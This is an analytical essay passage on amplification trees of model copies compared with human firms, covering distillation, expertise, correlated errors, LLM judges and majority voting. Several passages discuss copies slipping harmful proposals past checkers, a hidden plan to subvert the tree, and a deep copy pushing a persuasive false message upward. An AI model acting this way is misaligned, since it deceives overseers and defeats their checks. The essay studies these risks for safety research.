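### Abilities that don't survive division

A tree can also lose an ability that the person it copies has. An experienced translator knows how a whole sentence should sound, but she can't use this knowledge if she receives three words at a time. Christiano constructed an extreme case in which a person's brain holds a yes-or-no answer for every string of zeros and ones. The answers follow no pattern, and the person can give one only after hearing the whole string at one digit per second. A copy that lasts fifteen minutes hears 900 digits. No arrangement of such copies can find the answer for a string of 1,000 digits,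 because the answers for shorter strings contain no information about it.

Christiano accepted that a tree would lose such abilities and could recover them only by "redoing it from scratch". If the ability depends on facts about the world, the tree has to study the world again, for instance by relearning translation from a large collection of texts. He was willing to accept this extra work. He cared about whether enough people could work out together how to do a task that none of them had trained for.

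This makes success depend on how well the copies can learn as a group, rather than on what they already know. The record of firms is therefore a rather poor guide, because firms almost never work this way. A firm that needs translations hires a translator instead of asking ten thousand people who speak only one of the languages to work out the other.

### What the model learns between rounds

The algebra challenge is about the tree before any distillation, when copies pass on what they learn only through messages. In the full training loop, distillation also changes the copies by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The next model then needs only one step for a skill that took the tree many steps.

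If each person asks ten subquestions and distillation loses nothing, the sixth trained model matches a tree of 111,111 people. To produce an example for the next round, the developers need only one person and ten quick calls to that model. A firm has no equivalent process. An experienced engineer can teach her successor a good deal, but the successor still has to go to school, and the engineer can't pass on her skill to a thousand people overnight.

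Even so, perfect distillation doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection. The sixth model would match a tree of 111,111 people who each started the day knowing only arithmetic. If no tree of such people can work out calculus, a model that copies the tree exactly can't either, however many rounds of distillation the developers run.

Yudkowsky made a similar point with the game of Go. Suppose a neural network finds slightly better moves the longer it runs. A developer trains another network to immediately produce what the first would reach after 100 steps, lets it run for 200 more, and repeats the process. If the original network would stop improving at some level even with unlimited time, the new ones can't get past that level either, because they get no outside feedback on whether their moves are improving. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as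 long as they like. But he expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face.

Real distillation is inexact, and this might help. The easiest way for a network to predict the slopes of thousands of curves may be to form something like the concept of a slope, which none of the copies had. It could then answer questions that the tree would get wrong. But a network can also learn a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar questions. The experiments in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) were all on toy problems, so they don't show which outcome to expect on harder ones.

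If the network does form the concept, the tree becomes more capable, but the understanding is in the network's weights, and the overseers who supplied the training examples may not share it. In a firm, by contrast, the engineer who understands calculus can explain her design and answer questions about it.

### Copies that start with an education

Yudkowsky's copies began with arithmetic, and Christiano and colleagues' model began by answering at random. A developer building a tree in 2026 would more likely start with a pretrained language model, which has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Pretraining changes the comparison with firms more than any other development since 2018.

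In an April 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) compared AI models with human researchers, who are confined to narrow fields by the burden of knowledge. He described research as a walk along a corridor of closed doors, where people mostly try the doors close to what they already know. He cited a study of papers and patents that found work had less impact the further its authors had moved from their previous subjects. This penalty grew from the 1970s to the 1990s, and again from the 1990s to the 2010s. AI models train on more or less everything people have written, so they can combine ideas from fields that no single person has mastered, and each question costs very little.

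A copy of such a model doesn't need to spend a day learning algebra. It can use calculus from the start of its run, and it can explain Hessian-free optimization, which researchers published years ago. It spends almost none of its time learning the subject, at least if the subject is well documented. The single agents in the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues had to combine medicine, statistics and programming, which the copies in Yudkowsky's challenge couldn't have done.

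So employees' years of training are no longer a strong reason to expect a tree to do worse than a firm on well-documented subjects. The original challenge still applies to ideas that nobody has written about. If one part of a tree invents a concept, copies elsewhere have to learn it within their run or wait for the next round of distillation. A fair version of the challenge today would replace Hessian-free optimization with an idea absent from the training text and too hard to master in a single run. Longer runs and stronger models make such ideas rarer, but some presumably still exist.

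Pretraining also doesn't help much with HCH as Christiano first defined it. An exact imitation of Hugh knows only what Hugh knows, so if Hugh never studied medicine, his copies haven't either. Designers can let the copies use everything the underlying model knows, but they then give up part of the reason for trusting an imitation. Yudkowsky liked exact imitation because a copy of a decent person would be just as decent. Christiano never thought exact imitation was plausible and hoped to rely on other safeguards, such as having a stronger system inspect the reasoning of a weaker one.

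Jones was cautious about how much the broad knowledge of AI models would speed up research. His examples included GNoME, a specialized system from Google DeepMind that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. Such a proposal is often only the start of a project, because someone still has to find out whether the material is useful. If AI did 80% of the work on a project a hundred times faster and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole project would go less than five times faster. Similarly, a tree of copies with textbook knowledge of rivers would still need someone to measure the river.

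### Good members and a harmful process

People can act on their values only as far as they understand the situation. Suppose two doctors prescribe drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together. A pharmacist who wants to protect the patient will notice the danger and call the doctors. A delivery driver may care about the patient just as much, but he hands over both packages because he can't tell that anything is wrong.

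Yudkowsky used this idea to argue that a system made of good parts isn't necessarily good. If we train kind and moral people to operate the parts of a Turing machine, and none of them can see what the program does, their kindness has no effect on the result. Letting them write a different symbol whenever they saw fit wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell which symbol would prevent harm. He applied the same reasoning to Searle's Chinese room. The system as a whole may understand Chinese, but the man inside doesn't, so he can't order the food he likes in Chinese.

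The algebra challenge therefore casts doubt on a tree's safety as well as its capability. If the one-day copies fail to invent Hessian-free optimization, the tree is merely weak. If they invent it without understanding it, they can't judge whether someone is using it for good or evil.

Dai saw a related danger in very small tasks. Much of what people know about being helpful is as hard to put into words as a translator's feeling for a sentence. This includes knowing what a request really means and when to check with the person who made it. Someone who sees only a fragment of a request may be unable to use this knowledge and may follow the fragment too literally. Christiano hoped to start with copies that were only modestly skilled at being helpful but avoided the worst mistakes, and he hoped their skill would grow as the tree grew.

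Pretraining makes ignorance a less likely cause of harm, but a copy still needs to see the whole task. A copy that has learned pharmacology can recognize a dangerous drug combination only if it sees both prescriptions. The coders in the sepsis experiment had surely learned how deadly sepsis is, yet their teams caught fewer cases than single agents did.

### Who understands the whole firm

A reader of Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano offered firms as a counterexample, because they achieve things that no individual could, and do so without anyone running a program they don't understand. The reader judged firms only moderately harmful and thought this was because executives have "a pretty good idea of the whole picture", even though they rely on middle managers for the details. If that is right, firms have a protection that Yudkowsky's tree lacks, and judging the tree by their record makes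 it look safer than it is.

Studies of real organizations support the claim only in part. For *A field study of the software design process for large systems* (1988), Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe interviewed people from 17 large software projects. These were mostly military systems that took hundreds of people five years or more, according to C2 Wiki's *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, a page of notes and quotations from the study. On many projects, one or two people, usually senior systems engineers, took prime responsibility. They are probably the best examples of what the reader had in mind. But Curtis and colleagues also list a thin spread of knowledge about the field in which the software would be used as one of three major problems, so people who understood both the software and its purpose seem to have been scarce.

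In other organizations, nobody may understand how the whole works until someone sets out to map it. In *Moving off the Map*, Huising (2019) studied employees on teams that mapped how their own organizations worked. They had assumed that their organization was deliberately designed and fairly stable, but learned from the mapping that people were continually producing it through their dealings with each other. Psych Safety's summary of the research, also titled *Moving off the Map*, describes what they found as patchy and largely uncoordinated. It adds that most of those who engaged deeply in the mapping later chose to leave their central roles because they had come to believe those roles reproduced the organization's inefficiencies.

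These findings weaken the reader's explanation. If many firms run for years without anyone who understands the whole, and most of them do no great harm, something else must be keeping them fairly safe. The lack of such a person in a tree would then matter less than it first appears.

But the employees in Huising's study did come to understand their organizations once they had studied the maps. A person could follow the steps in their work, and they had enough time to put the steps together. Yudkowsky's novices couldn't understand Hessian-free optimization even with a complete map of what every other copy was doing. In a firm, someone could usually understand a process if there were a reason to look into it. A tree of one-day novices lacks this ability, but a tree of pretrained copies may have it if one copy can take in enough of the process within a single run.

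### Where the harm would come from

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that well-meaning parts can make up a harmful system. But he argued that the tree could be safe because combining parts doesn't by itself make a system harmful. In his view, harm comes from specific optimization pressures, meaning processes that select for results without regard to what the people in charge want. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat.

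The distinction matters most when a tree uses search in place of insight, as in the puzzle about the street. Suppose the copies can't see how to solve a problem, so they generate many proposals and choose the one that a checking copy rates highest. Most proposals are merely good or bad. But suppose that one in 10,000 is harmful and happens to look better to the checker than any sound proposal could. The chance that the tree chooses a harmful one then depends on how many it compares:

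| Proposals compared | Chance that the chosen one is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% |

The harm in this example comes from selecting for whatever impresses the checker. Every copy means well, and the proposals are no worse in the last row than in the first. A firm that compares five proposals from experienced engineers is near the top of the table, so its good record is weak evidence about a tree that compares 100,000.

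One commenter accused Christiano of ignoring such pressures, which exist even between ordinary employers and employees. Christiano answered that he was trying to remove them and had never claimed to have succeeded. He worried that people in the tree may search hard for solutions to keep up with competitors, that ideas may spread because they are good at spreading, and that a copy may start to pursue a harmful aim, either at random or in particular situations. Each of these could happen in a firm too, though a firm's experienced members are more likely than a novice to notice.

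He proposed having many copies share the work of checking. If a proposal contains a hidden plan to subvert the tree, that plan has to involve reasoning about how to do so, and he hoped that a tree could break that reasoning into parts and recognize it. In the example above, checkers that reduced the harmful share from one in 10,000 to one in ten million would lower the chance of at least one harmful proposal among 10,000 from 63% to 0.1%.

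Whether checkers can become that good depends again on what they can understand. A copy that knows hydraulics can judge a plan for the bridge's piers far better than one that has only just learned algebra. But in a tree the same model also writes the plans, so each improvement in its knowledge may both make checkers better at detecting bad proposals and make those proposals harder to detect.

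## Diverse expertise and identical copies

An engineering firm can have a bridge plan checked by someone whose training differs from the writer's. A hydrologist may notice a danger that an accountant would miss, and the accountant may notice that the town can't afford the repair. In an amplification tree, copies of the same reasoner write and check the plan. How much this difference matters depends on what a firm gains from employing different kinds of people.

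People can differ in what they know, how they work and where they go wrong. A hydrologist and an accountant know different things. Two hydrologists with the same education may still assess a bridge's flood risk differently, one by simulating the river on a computer and the other by looking up what happened to similar bridges. But if both rely on the same faulty flood records, they will misjudge the same bridges despite their different methods.

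Differences in ability and differences in knowledge can require opposite arrangements of a group's members. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) simulated agents that solve problems while communicating with their neighbors. Mixing agents with different abilities worked best throughout. When agents differed in knowledge, they did better in the long run if neighbors knew similar things, because this preserved the variety of knowledge across the network.

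### Why firms employ specialists

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, explains specialization by the cost of learning. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest up to people who have studied the rare ones. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem, because a worker who is stuck can pass the problem up without knowing what kind it is.

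Suppose that 80% of a firm's cases are common problems, which take a year to learn, and 20% are rare problems, which take another nine years. Everyone works for 30 years after training. A specialist handles a rare problem in half the time a worker spends on a case, so ten workers encounter just enough rare problems to keep one specialist busy. The table shows how many years each arrangement uses to handle the same cases.

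| Arrangement | Years of training | Years of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people who learn everything | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Ten people who learn the common problems, and one specialist | 19 | 330 | 349 |
| Ten copies that already know everything | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Ten such copies, and one more that handles the rare problems | 0 | 330 | 330 |

The human firm saves 51 years of training by employing a specialist. It pays an eleventh member but doesn't have to teach the other ten things they would seldom use.

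Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, used data on American lawyers' earnings and assignments to estimate that hierarchies of this kind raise the output of legal services by at least 30%. The estimate depends on the assumptions of the economic model they fitted to the data. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, report that the few empirical studies available had confirmed many of the theory's main implications.

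Copies that already know everything can't gain anything by passing rare problems to each other. Their developers pay for training once, and every new copy has the knowledge at no extra cost, so a handoff only wastes time. Copies that can solve only the common problems do worse than the firm, because the copy above knows no more than the copy below. A fifth of the cases remain unsolved unless the copies can work out the answers from scratch. The comparison with firms therefore depends on whether each copy knows everything a firm's members know between them or only what one member knows.

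Some specialization is useful even among copies with a complete education. If one copy has read a 400-page inspection file, it knows things the others don't. In strong HCH, where copies remain available, sending that copy questions about the file takes less computation than having every copy read it. A developer might also use a small model for common problems and a large one for the rest. That would bring back Garicano's hierarchy, but its members would no longer be copies of one reasoner.

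### Diversity against ability

Garicano's specialists are useful because they know more about some problems. A stronger claim is that variety can be worth more than ability. The best-known argument for it is by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe a problem as a set of possible solutions, each with a value V(x), and exactly one best solution. A problem solver is a rule φ that starts at a solution x and stops at a solution φ(x). They assume the following:

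- A solver never ends at a worse solution than it started from, and running it again from its stopping point changes nothing.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one solver in the population can find an improvement.
- One solver has a better average result than any other.

In Hong and Page's model, members of a group take turns working on a problem, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can improve the solution. Solvers are drawn at random from a population, and the same one can be drawn repeatedly. Hong and Page prove that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger, such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers does better than a group of the N₁ best individuals from a separate draw of N.

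*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example that can be worked through by hand. Its four solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The table shows where each of three solvers stops and what happens when some of them work together.

| Who works on the problem | Start at a | Start at b | Start at c | Start at d | Average value |
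|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 1, or any number of copies of it | b | b | d | d | 0.75 |
| Solver 2 | a | c | c | d | 0.69 |
| Solver 3 | b | b | c | d | 0.69 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | c | c | c | d | 0.81 |
| Solvers 1 and 2 | d | d | d | d | 1 |

Solver 1 is the best individual, but a million copies of it stay stuck at b. The two weaker solvers do better together than all those copies, because each can continue from a point where the other stops.

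Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers searched a circle of 2,000 points with random values between 0 and 100. Each solver repeatedly checked three fixed distances ahead, up to a maximum of 12 or 20 points. With a maximum of 20, the ten best solvers reached an average of 93.5 as a group, and ten random ones reached 96.1. But in one run with a maximum of 12, the best individual solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so choosing at random gave up very little ability. Because the values were independent, a solver could learn nothing about a point from the points near it, and so could not have expertise as an engineer would understand it.

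In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It must also assume that no two solutions have the same value. With that assumption, the whole population working together always finds the best solution, while the best solver alone sometimes fails. The theorem then follows almost immediately, because the group of "best" solvers consists of copies of one solver.

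Thompson illustrated this with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. If you roll it fifty times, you will almost certainly pick each solver at least once. If you roll it 10,000 times and keep only the best fifty picks, they will almost certainly all be copies of the same solver. An employer can't hire from a supply of clones, so she concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring. Hong and Page had already noted that the best solvers are identical only in the simple version of their proof, and merely similar in a more general version.

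She also repeated the simulation and found that groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median of 200 random groups. In her view, the simulation showed the well-known benefits of randomness in algorithms and had little to do with diversity.

The College Fix's news article *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study* strongly favors Thompson but ends with Page's reply. Page considered the missing assumption a technicality, since two random values have zero probability of being exactly equal. He said the other conditions were strict because he and Hong wanted to show that a random group could always win, and the simulation suggested that it often wins under looser conditions too. He accepted that ability would beat diversity under other conditions, and said a group's potential depends on both.

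Researchers still dispute Hong and Page's theorem that diversity trumps ability. Romaniega replaced its assumptions with ones he considered more realistic, without clones, and derived a theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that they give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability, although it sometimes may. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, argues that critics were too quick to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. In research summarized in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity mattered more when groups estimated a quantity, while individual ability tended to matter more for hard technical problems.

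The theorem's use of clones makes it a poor guide to hiring. Those clones resemble the identical copies in an amplification tree, but they differ in an important way that Thompson's criticism exposes, which is that they can't divide the work. As she puts it, ten copies of one algorithm set to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times. A tree is supposed to give each copy a different part of the job. In Romaniega's example, a root could start four copies of solver 1 at the four different solutions and keep the best result, which would be d. Having identical members is therefore a serious handicap when they all start on a question from the same place, but much less of one when somebody can divide the question well.

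### What a hundred opinions are worth

A tree must give several copies the same question to get a second opinion or a majority vote on each step. How much the extra opinions help depends on how often the copies make the same mistakes.

Suppose that n judges estimate the cost of repairing a bridge. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ² plus a term rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of judges. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

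σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 10 judges | 100 judges | A million judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As n grows, m approaches 1/r. A hundred copies with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent judges, and adding more copies cannot raise that number above two. If a single estimate is typically wrong by $1 million, the average of a hundred independent estimates is typically wrong by $100,000. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, their average is typically wrong by about $710,000.

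Adding one outsider can improve a group's estimate more than adding any number of extra copies. Suppose an engineer is only as accurate as a single copy, but her errors are unrelated to the copies' errors. Adding her estimate to those of the hundred copies, with the right weighting, makes the combined estimate about as accurate as one from three independent judges instead of two.

The formula assumes that the judges are right on average. If every copy underestimates repairs by $2 million, the average will be $2 million too low however many copies there are. The formula also applies only to opinions on the same question. The copy that prices the bridge repair and the copy that reads the inspection report answer different questions, so a correlation between their errors matters less, unless both overlook something that would have alerted the root to a possible problem.

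### How similar language models' mistakes are

The correlation between copies has to be measured, but researchers have mostly measured it between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Data | Models | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected by chance |
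|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| A leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face questions, a shared base architecture raised the agreement rate by about 8 percentage points and a shared developer by about 7. Accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes than weak ones did, even when they came from different developers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

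These agreement rates aren't correlations, so the 60% can't be used as r in the formula. In a third part of the study, twenty models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared their ratings with human ones. The gaps between model and human ratings had an average correlation of about 0.65 between models. Taken at face value, this makes the twenty models worth about 1.5 independent judges.

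The true correlation is probably lower, because a mistake by the human rater shows up in the gap between every model's rating and the human's. If the models' errors were independent of each other and the same size as the human rater's, the measured correlation would still be 0.5. Rating a résumé is also partly a matter of taste.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that adjusts for chance agreement and takes account of how likely a model was to choose each option:

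similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means two models agree no more than chance, which is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. A score of one means they agree completely. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

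This similarity affects how models judge each other. A large Qwen model, acting as judge, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which has an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a judge marks a mistake as correct when it would have made the same mistake, which helps explain this favoritism.

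Similarity may also limit what models can learn from each other. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially differed more. This is a concern for distillation, because an amplification tree's training examples all come from one reasoner. But a tree that divides questions well should produce answers its copies could not give directly, so its output may differ usefully from theirs.

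Copies of one model presumably make more similar mistakes than the different models in these studies. If the developers turn off random sampling, two copies that receive identical input should give the same answer, so their mistakes would have a correlation of 1.

### Roles, documents and random variation

A developer who wants variety can tell one copy to act as a hydrologist and another to act as an accountant. Whether this helps depends on what kind of variety was missing. Giving two copies different documents makes their knowledge differ, and telling one to simulate the river and the other to study past floods can make their methods differ, if the model can do both.

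A role can also direct a copy's attention. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, the safety lead helped most teams. It had no extra knowledge of sepsis, but its role gave it a reason to look at the whole program.

Assigning roles is less likely to remove mistakes that come from the model's training. If the model has learned a wrong rule about river erosion, the copy assigned to be a hydrologist and the copy assigned to be an accountant have both learned it. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wu and others, which found that a single model's output lacks variety and that neither different prompts nor more random sampling solved the problem.

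Random variation can even make a group look more independent without making it more accurate. Divide each copy's error into a part that all copies share, with variance S, and an individual part with variance D. Then

r = S/(S + D)

Averaging the copies' judgments removes the individual part of their errors but leaves the shared part. If both parts have a variance of 1, the correlation between copies is 0.5, and the variance of the average can't fall below 1. If the developer raises the individual variance to 9 by making the copies more random, the correlation falls to 0.1, and a large group is worth ten independent judges instead of two. But each of those judges is much worse, with a variance of 10 instead of 2, so the variance of the average still can't fall below 1.

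A developer therefore has to reduce the errors that the copies share. If every copy relied on the same wrong traffic count, giving some of them a different count would help. If the mistake is in the model's weights, the developer needs a different model or a person.

### What sameness makes easier

Specialists have to explain themselves to each other. Wentworth overheard a designer and an engineer misunderstand each other about a web page, which two copies of one model would probably have avoided. A copy that prices a repair can use a technical term from hydrology without wondering whether the root will understand it.

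Hong and Page deliberately left such problems out of their comparison, although they noted that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and more trouble communicating. A copy largely avoids the difficulty of working with strangers because it can predict how another copy will read a question by considering how it would read the question itself. This works well for questions that copies write for each other, but if the root misreads the town's original request, every copy it consults may find the misreading natural.

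Copies also have the same tastes, which is useful when a task depends on personal judgment. Cotra gave the example of choosing where to buy a house among hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighborhoods. Her clones could each examine one feature of one neighborhood, such as safety or walkability, and other clones could combine their reports. A real-estate agent might know more about prices, but would have to guess how much she cares about walking to a café.

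### The business owner and the lawyer

Most tasks need expert knowledge as well as knowledge of what the client wants. Wentworth used the example of a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. Suppose the business owner sells machines on credit and wants to keep legal ownership of them until the buyer has paid. She knows that her best customer always pays two months late, so a contract that lets her reclaim a machine after one month would ruin the relationship. The lawyer doesn't know this unless the business owner mentions it.

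The lawyer knows that in the United States such a clause generally won't protect the owner against the buyer's other creditors unless she also files a public notice. The owner has no reason to ask about a filing she has never heard of, and reading the contract carefully wouldn't show her that it depends on one. An impostor could give her an equally polished contract and never mention the notice.

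Wentworth's objection about telling experts from frauds applies to anyone the client hires to check her lawyer, but it doesn't account for the fact that she could ask five lawyers separately what might go wrong. If the real lawyers all mention the notice and the impostors each invent a different worry, she can tell from the real lawyers' agreement whom to trust, even though she knows no law.

The method fails if the impostors all learned from the same bad template, since they would then agree with each other as well. Similarly, five copies of one model may agree only because they have the same training.

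An exact HCH tree of the owner has a different problem, because none of her copies knows contract law. Shah thought it possible that 2^100 copies could draft a contract at least as well as an owner who was already an expert. They could divide the statutes and court cases among themselves, and all of them would remember the customer who pays late. But they would have to reproduce a lawyer's training in short runs, and the root could judge the result only from reports by copies that were also beginners.

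But a pretrained model already has expertise in much of contract law, so the root can see when a draft fails to mention the public notice and judge whether a copy's legal argument is sound. Wentworth's objection is therefore much weaker for such a tree, and the problems owners have when they hire lawyers are a poor guide to what it can do. Someone still has to give the tree the fact about the customer, because legal expertise doesn't include it.

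The owner, who is outside the tree, is hardly better off. She still receives a polished contract that she can't evaluate, and she now has to decide whether the model has real legal expertise. If there is a gap in its knowledge of the law, the root and all the copies share it, so she will get no warning of it.

### Shared flaws and thorough tests

Firms often protect themselves by having people with different backgrounds review the same design. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous designs. If three reviewers make errors independently, 0.1% of dangerous designs get past all three, but if the reviewers are copies with the same blind spots, 10% do. To the extent that firms are safe because their reviewers vary, judging a tree of identical copies by firms' safety records overestimates how safe the tree is.

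A misleading argument can also spread further among copies than among different people. Wentworth imagined a copy deep in the tree that ignores its task and instead replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, then gives a persuasive argument. Suppose the argument would convince 30% of people and has to convince five members in turn. Its chance of convincing five unrelated people is about 0.2%, but five copies would tend to react alike, so its chance of convincing all of them could be close to 30%.

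Using identical copies also changes how harm is distributed. Suppose a firm has 1,000 engineers, and each has an independent 1% chance of holding some dangerous misconception. About ten will have it, and most of their colleagues could correct them. If a model has the same 1% chance, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 of its copies have the misconception and a 99% chance that none do. The average is ten in both cases, but the tree has a small chance of a failure that no member would notice. That is worse than a few correctable errors if the damage is permanent.

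Testers can do more to reduce that chance for one model than for a thousand people. If a model answers 3,000 random test questions without a dangerous mistake, its testers can be 95% confident that it makes such mistakes less than 0.1% of the time on questions of that kind. To be equally confident about each of 1,000 engineers, they would need three million answers. Testers can also find out what caused a mistake by giving a fresh copy the same question with one detail changed, whereas an engineer would remember the first version. Once developers correct a flaw, every later copy benefits, although distillation produces a new model that needs testing again.

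The tests are only as good as their questions and marking. If the developers save money by using a similar model to mark the answers, it may mark the most dangerous mistakes as correct because it would have made them too. The similarity that Goel and colleagues found among capable models suggests that buying the marker from another company may not be enough to prevent this. For a bridge, the testers could use old cases in which engineers later found out whether the piers held, but no such answers exist for a transit system that nobody has built yet.

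## Cheap members, very large numbers and shared procedures

A town that wants a second opinion on its bridge has to pay a second engineer, while running a second copy takes only some computing time. Firms therefore reserve repeated checks for mistakes that would be expensive, but a tree could check everything several times. Its developers can also design one working procedure for every copy and run far more copies than any organization has staff. This suggests that a tree could outperform a firm, although a false and persuasive message also has many more chances to arise and spread in a very large tree.

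### Three attempts at every step

Suppose a job has 100 steps, every step must be right, and a member gets each one wrong 1% of the time. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Now let three copies attempt each step independently and accept the answer that most of them give. A step fails only if at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

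The chance that all 100 steps are right rises to 97%. Longer jobs need more attempts:

| Attempts at each step | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 3 | 97% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 91% | Less than 0.01% |
| 7 | More than 99.9% | 99.7% | 71% |
| 9 | More than 99.9% | 99.99% | 99% |

Suppose a job has 100 steps, and each step costs $100 when an engineer does it and ten cents when a copy does. Doing every step three times to catch errors raises the cost from $10,000 to $30,000 for the firm and from $10 to $30 for the tree. Few clients would pay the extra $20,000, so the error rates of real firms partly reflect the cost of checking.

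The table's figures are correct only if the copies' mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. If every copy makes the same mistake on one step in 1,000, no number of attempts can raise the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly above about 90%, and for 10,000 steps the chance is practically zero.

### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models working alone failed on stacks of more than five or six disks.

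Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to separate runs of a fairly small model, GPT-4.1 mini. A run received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next run. For every move, the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of any other. If a single run is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the winner is right with probability

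1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. With an error rate of 0.1%, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of getting through all the moves, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The system made every move correctly.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer jobs would need few extra votes. But this depends on dividing the job into small pieces. Two runs that each plan 1,000 moves will seldom both get all of them right, so their answers rarely match and voting fails. At an error rate of 1%, the paper's cost formula implies that assigning 1,000 moves to each run would cost about 17,000 times as much as assigning one.

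Shared mistakes were rare. When the model answered the same 10,000 sampled moves twice, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), because a long answer usually meant the model had become confused. About 10% of answers above roughly 700 tokens were wrong. Discarding such answers helped mainly by making it less common for the first two votes to both be wrong.

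The puzzle is unusually easy to divide. The position of the disks contains everything a run needs to know about the half a million moves before it. Every run received a strategy known to work, and each move had one right answer, so a program could compare the votes exactly. Meyerson and colleagues chose to test whether the model could carry out a plan, and left finding one for later. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where agents proposed ways of dividing the problem and voted on them.

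A town's decision about its bridge has none of these advantages. Nobody gives the copies a strategy, and two sound cost estimates seldom agree to the dollar. The experiment is strong evidence that votes that take little compute can remove random errors from a very long job that someone has already divided well, but it doesn't show whether a tree would find a good division by itself.

### Knowing what to check

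Joe Collman commented to Wentworth that HCH could devote more than 99% of its effort to robustness, which means using at least 100 times the effort that the work alone would take. A firm whose report costs $50,000 to write can't spend $5 million on it, but a tree that produces the same report for $5 might well spend $500.

Collman didn't want the root to divide a hard question immediately, because a bad first split could spoil all the work below it. The root would instead pass the question unchanged to something like a scientific community, where some teams would judge which of the others' approaches deserved more work. Any copy could ask what a question meant and follow a reference back to whoever had asked it. Collman also imagined the reasoner as a carefully chosen team of people rather than one person. He didn't accept the comparison with large bureaucracies, whose members have different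 values and which must spend resources on every correction.

Wentworth replied that someone would still have to know how to make all this checking useful. If the answer to every objection is that the people in the tree could take some precaution, the proposal depends on a long list of precautions that nobody has written down. The root could ask its copies to write the list, but they would need to know what belonged on it, and so would any further copies they asked. Watching the tree at work wouldn't help either, because an observer who doesn't know which question the tree failed to ask can't notice that it is missing.

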